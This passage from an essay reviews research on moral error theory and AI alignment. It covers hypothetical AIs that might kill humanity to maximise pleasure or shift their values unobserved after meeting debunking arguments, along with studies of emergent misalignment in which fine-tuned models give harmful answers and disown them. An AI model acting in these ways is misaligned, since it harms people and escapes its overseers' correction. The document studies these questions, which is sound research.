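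Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, is inclined to think that there is no objective morality, and suggests that in that case the AI could shut down or do something else that people have judged harmless. He also considers what would happen if the AI did discover an objective morality. Suppose it found that an act is right only if no other act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn the accessible universe into machinery for generating pleasant experiences. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everybody would probably die.

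Bostrom would rather keep a preserve for us, perhaps the Milky Way, and use the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure. He thinks someone could choose this and still place great weight on morality. Häggström shares the preference but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality that much weight. The choice affects only the Milky Way, and on this theory the preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström thinks that would be a far greater wrong than any ever committed on Earth.

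An AI with a goal based on what people believe or want would leave us our galaxy unless we came to think that we should give it up. If moral facts exist and are as Häggström fears, the AI would be doing something morally terrible on our behalf. If error theory is true, leaving us the galaxy would not be morally terrible, and most of us would be relieved.

### Beliefs with a suspicious history

Another criticism of people's moral beliefs is that people would hold them whether or not they were true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example based on one of Joyce's. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments,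 natural selection played the role of the pill, because it shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, regardless of what was morally true.

An AI whose goal contains B(Ana, G(r)) can go on following Ana's belief wherever it came from. But Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter even if builders aim only at what people prefer. People may want an AI to take the best evidence into account, and some of that evidence may be about where their values came from. If the AI follows the wishes people would have if they were better informed, debunking arguments could change those wishes.

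They could also change whose wishes count. If people want the AI to ignore the preferences of digital minds only because their ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with such minds, the builders would have a reason to distrust the exclusion. An AI that follows people's beliefs exactly as they hold them avoids such problems, but it also acts on all their prejudices.

Dale and Saad doubt that current ways of teaching values to machines would prepare an AI for debunking arguments. An AI that learns by imitation would need examples of people responding well to these arguments, and experts disagree about what a good response is. An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour has the same difficulty. Developers also train AIs by asking people which of two attempts at a task is better. A thousand such comparisons were enough to teach one system to do a backflip, because people can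 recognise a good backflip without being able to do one. Most people have had no training in evaluating debunking arguments, so their comparisons would be a poor guide.

Dale and Saad think that trying to keep the arguments away from a highly capable AI would fail, because it would probably have internet access and could reconstruct them from what it knew about evolution. It might also notice the gap in its knowledge and conclude that somebody had hidden a good reason to change its values. If it first met the arguments after training, its values might shift when nobody was checking. But training it to accept every such argument would quickly turn it against the values its developers had given it, and training it to accept only the good ones would require people to agree on which those are. An AI that took the history of beliefs seriously might also question its own values, since it would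 know that people had put them there.

They recommend that an AI err on the side of changing its values too little, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good response won't make a dangerous AI safe. They also recommend that it ask a human overseer before doing anything high-stakes. They present debunking as a test case for other philosophical arguments that could change an AI's values, and moral error theory is an obvious candidate. If an AI gave up G(r) and then asked its overseer about the wallet, someone else could at least check the argument before the AI left the wallet on the floor.

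Dale and Saad themselves propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. In a small version, three copies of GPT-4 might play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties, and a defender of common-sense morality. To test them, researchers would give them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was fictional. If the rule required unanimity, one vote against would save him. Dale and Saad admit that the scheme is less suitable for combat or motorway driving, where doing nothing can be just as dangerous.

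## What trained language models show

Language models have no separately written goal, so researchers need experiments to find out whether a model could stop using "good" to choose its actions and still represent what people believe to be good. They have tested how well models predict people's moral verdicts, whether models distinguish their own view from one they attribute to someone else, and what happens when further training makes a model misbehave. None of these models changed because it had accepted moral error theory. The experiments measure only models' outputs and the network activity that accompanies them, so any conclusion about goals is an inference.

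### Predicting people's verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral verdict. They trained it on crowdsourced moral judgements about fairly uncontroversial cases, according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*.

Delphi's verdicts read like moral judgements, but it was trained to match what people had said. Its score therefore can't show whether it held moral beliefs or only predicted other people's. Its behaviour can't show this either, because Delphi doesn't act on its verdicts.

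Changes in wording easily altered Delphi's verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes some of the errors that Jiang and colleagues reported. Delphi labelled torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but okay "if others don't see it". It labelled genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Misjudging a familiar case because it was reworded is a more ordinary failure than misjudging new cases, which is what philosophers who think moral concepts are shapeless expect of outsiders.

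*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* does not treat these errors as a reason against learning from crowds. Its argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a crowd is more likely to be correct than any one member if the members answer independently and each is more likely than not to be correct. If error theory is true, nothing is morally wrong, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a crowd that calls something wrong. But an AI that only ascribes moral beliefs needs to know what the crowd believes, and the crowd's answers are the best evidence of that.

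*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares how newer models and people rate violations of social norms. The open-source models rated violations as more wrong than people did. Claude rated them less wrong, and the other closed models came close to the human ratings. The open-source models also rated social appropriateness higher than people did, so they may just tend to give high ratings.

The models did worse at describing how people react. When someone breaks a norm, people close to the offender may feel ashamed, or guilty that they didn't prevent it. Among the emotions people reported as observers, shame and guilt together made up about 19% when they had strong ties to the offender and about 9% when the offender was a stranger. The models left these emotions out and predicted that observers would punish and intervene more than people do. If Ana's brother kept a wallet, such a model might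 predict that she would report him, but not that she would be embarrassed.

A model may reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. One judge may call a broken promise wrong because it hurt somebody, and another because it was a promise. They will disagree about a broken promise that hurts nobody. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the reasons that people and models give, as well as their verdicts, using cases adapted from ETHICS, a commonly used set of moral test questions.

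It also matters whose verdicts a model predicts. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Cao and colleagues that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American cultural norms and adapted less well to others. If Ana's station is in Jakarta, a model with this bias may attribute typical American opinions to her.

*Exploring Cultural Variations* measures such errors on moral questions by comparing models with the World Values Survey, which covers 55 countries, and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which covers 39. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses the same two surveys. The Pew data include only about 100 respondents per country for the relevant questions. A national figure near 50% from a sample that small can easily be ten percentage points off by chance, so a model that misses it by ten points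 may still be right about the country.

### Three questions about a burglary

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to separating a model's own verdicts from its expectations of other people. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime and knows the offender. In one, the witness sees a break-in, and the burglar is their best friend. The researchers then ask one of three questions:

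- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

In this case, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, but that people don't do it. The full experiment varied the crime, its severity and how close the witness was to the offender, for a total of 1,296 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt three times to o3-mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

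In every model, the median rate of "yes" answers to the first question was above 90%, and closeness to the offender made little difference. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

So these models can endorse one action while predicting that people will take another. But predicting what people do is different from ascribing moral beliefs to them, since a woman who covers for her brother may well believe that she ought to report him. The experiment needed a fourth question, "Do people think it is right to report it?" Without it, the results are compatible with a model that uses a single classifier for both its own verdicts and people's moral beliefs, and has some knowledge of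 how often people act against those beliefs.

The predictions may also be inaccurate. As a check, the researchers asked four people whether each of 80 cases should be reported, but their answers can't show how often people would report them.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) puts a model in a situation and logs what it does, instead of only asking it to state a decision with a question like "Do you report it?" A model may call an act wrong when asked as an observer and then do it as the agent, which would make it resemble Brink's amoralist.

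*Principled Under Pressure* builds on a finding by Reblitz-Richardson about how this gap might arise. The models in that study acquired broad moral knowledge while learning to predict text. Later training added a much narrower control that makes them refuse certain requests and uses only a small part of that knowledge. If so, developers might be able to change the control and leave the knowledge intact. Changing the knowledge while trying to preserve the control would be riskier, because damage to the knowledge could also remove information the control uses.

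### Confirming a false belief

An AI that accepted error theory would constantly have to report moral beliefs that it considered false.

Some models have trouble recognizing that a person holds a false belief, even when the belief has nothing to do with morality. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, on 13,000 questions built from 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. One type of question has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes, whether or not p is true. The models got this right 92.1% of the time when p was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 22.0%.

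One of the false sentences was about the Chinese government lending dragons to zoos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to accept that the user believed it. (The villager with a dragon problem would have got no help there.)

The models did better with other people's beliefs. When asked "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", or the same question about Mary, they answered correctly about 80.7% of the time when p was false. Adding that another person did not believe p raised this to about 92%, excluding one model that the extra sentence confused. Perhaps the contrast made it clearer that the question was about belief.

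An AI that treated moral claims as false might therefore make more mistakes about the beliefs of the person it was talking to than about Ana's. If a traveller told it that he believed keeping a wallet was wrong, it might reply that he didn't believe this, because nothing is morally wrong. This is an extrapolation, since Suzgun and colleagues tested factual sentences, not moral ones.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test on ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were more accurate for true sentences than for false ones by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate for the false sentences.

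Nguyen and Salim also examined a sample of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In 43% of cases, the model mainly checked whether the sentence was true. When it did this with a false sentence, it confirmed the user's belief only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when it reasoned another way. When they then told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false sentences rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling the models they must check facts lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

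Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can recognise a stated belief but often answer as if asked whether the belief is true. They tried to correct this inside the network by reducing the model's attention to the sentence while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely affected the model's ability to identify whether the sentence was true. It brought little improvement in the other nine models. They did not test any closed frontier models.

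A plain instruction may therefore be enough to stop an AI from confusing Ana's opinion with its own. But both experiments included the belief in the question. An AI at the station would usually have to infer Ana's belief from what she did, which is harder than repeating it.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each internal measurement by a weight and adds up the results. If the total reliably distinguishes one kind of case from another, the model contains information about the difference. The weights also define a direction in the model's activity, and researchers can shift the activity along it to see whether the model's answers change.

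In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, both small models by current standards, using stories in which a character has a false belief and the reader knows better. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes of the models' internal activity could distinguish what the character believed from what the reader knew. Pushing the activity along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, even on tasks not used to train the probes, so the models seem to use this information when they answer. But the review also reports that models' representations of other people's beliefs shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter, whereas their representations of the reader's view are fairly stable.

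These stories are about ordinary facts. Studies of moral concepts have mostly looked instead at how models represent moral concerns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones, with one probe for each of six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, at each of 16 layers of the network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that such concerns correspond to separable directions, which resemble the distinctions people make and appear during training on text.

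A probe of this kind might respond just as strongly to "Ana thinks stealing is wrong" as to "Stealing is wrong", because both sentences are about morality. It might not even detect morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests whether components that seem to represent morality in 14 small and medium-sized models respond to moral content, to judgements of any kind (including those about bad manners and risky shortcuts), or just to a word such as "morally".

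None of these studies compares a model's own moral verdict with a moral belief it attributes to someone else. To do that, researchers could write stories in which a character, Ana, thinks people who find five euros may keep them, while the model's verdict is that they may not. They would train one probe to read the model's verdict and another to read Ana's belief. Then they could shift the model's activations along one probe's direction and see whether only one of the two answers changed.

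Language models can already do something similar with factual beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) has models play characters from earlier eras, who believe some things now known to be false. It measures how far training a model to play such a character shifts the direction in the network's activity that separates true statements from false ones. The directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The model could express the character's beliefs while its own representation of what is true stayed nearly the same, much as Evans-Pritchard could talk about witches without believing in them. But when training made a model misbehave, the similarity fell to about 0.58.

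### Training a model to misbehave

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called "emergent misalignment". This is the closest existing example of an AI that stops acting on ordinary moral standards, so it matters whether the altered models still represent those standards.

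*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces the effect in GPT-4o but finds it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Low rates of harmful answers may be weak evidence of the effect. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on harmless material about aesthetic preferences. Other researchers reported a slightly lower rate, 4.0%, after training on harmful code.

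Misaligned models can recover quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless training examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), training a model with questions about whether its answers were ethical restored good behaviour at every stage of misalignment. The paper concludes that the misaligned model could still tell right from wrong. That would explain the recovery, but relearning the difference would also explain it.

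*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives another reason to think the knowledge survives. It compares how likely different versions of a model are to produce a harmful answer, and finds that the misaligned version resembles the original text predictor, before developers trained it to behave well. Training on insecure code may therefore have weakened the effects of that later training without teaching the model anything new. If Reblitz-Richardson is right that models acquire their moral knowledge from text, that knowledge could remain. The shift in the truth direction is evidence against this, since it suggests that training on insecure code also changed how the model represents facts.

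In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked misaligned models about themselves. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. To measure harm, they took the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and scored it from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.07 before training to 0.71 after the trivia and 0.39 after the code. The models also rated themselves as more harmful after this training, and their ratings fell after further training on correct answers or secure code.

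A model that calls itself harmful must have some representation of what people count as harm, but other misaligned models describe themselves quite differently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of bad material. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed it descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

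| Training material | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries | Which AI the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | The misaligned one, in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | The well-behaved one, every time |
| Bad security advice | 97% | The well-behaved one, every time |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | The well-behaved one, every time |

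The model trained on insecure code also tended to disown its harmful answers. Asked to choose between an answer it had given and a substitute, it picked its own 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. It must therefore have been able to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

Weckauff and colleagues also had the models rate how harmful other models' answers were. All of them rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. This might mean that the models' sense of harm had weakened, but Weckauff and colleagues advise caution because unsure raters also tend towards the middle of a scale.

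### What the altered models make of other people

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a misaligned model can still ascribe moral views. Models answered a 30-question moral questionnaire as 100 characters, answering each question ten times per character. For example, they rated from 0 to 5 how far a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora would agree that all children need to learn respect for authority.

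Costa and Vicente tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each in its original form, after training on insecure code, and after the same amount of training on secure code. Training on insecure code made the answers cruder. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before this training and 73% afterwards. It also contradicted itself more, with its ten answers ranging over at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with none before.

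The altered models had not simply become less capable. None of the four did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a table and replying in the questionnaire's format. So training that worsened the models' conduct also seems to have damaged their ability to represent different people's moral views, which is a reason to doubt that developers can change one without affecting the other.

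However, part of the damage came from the extra training itself. After training on secure code, GPT-4o still chose 0 or 5 for 48% of its answers. Across the four models, the stability of repeated answers fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente also did not compare the answers with those of real people, so even before the extra training, GPT-4o may have been consistently wrong about what a specialist in Himalayan flora, for example, thinks about authority.

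When the altered models answered without playing a character, most rated nearly every moral concern highly, including care and fairness. Models told to play a malicious character rated care and fairness low. So the altered models behaved badly while endorsing moral statements, which one would not expect of an AI that had concluded that nothing is good. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) warns that such questionnaires don't necessarily reveal stable moral beliefs, and that models adjust their moral reasoning to the political identity a prompt suggests.

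Vaugrante and colleagues also gave their misaligned models a moral questionnaire, but asked how well each statement described the model's own opinion. Weckauff and colleagues asked about harm, and Costa and Vicente asked about invented characters. None of them asked what most people consider wrong, so nobody has shown that these models stopped behaving morally but still knew most people's moral views.

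The missing test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask a model how many people in a given country think it is wrong to keep a lost wallet, and compare its estimates with a survey. They would repeat this after training the model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to see how much of any change came from the insecurity. The misaligned OpenAI models in these studies are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken, so it would be worth testing a current model too.
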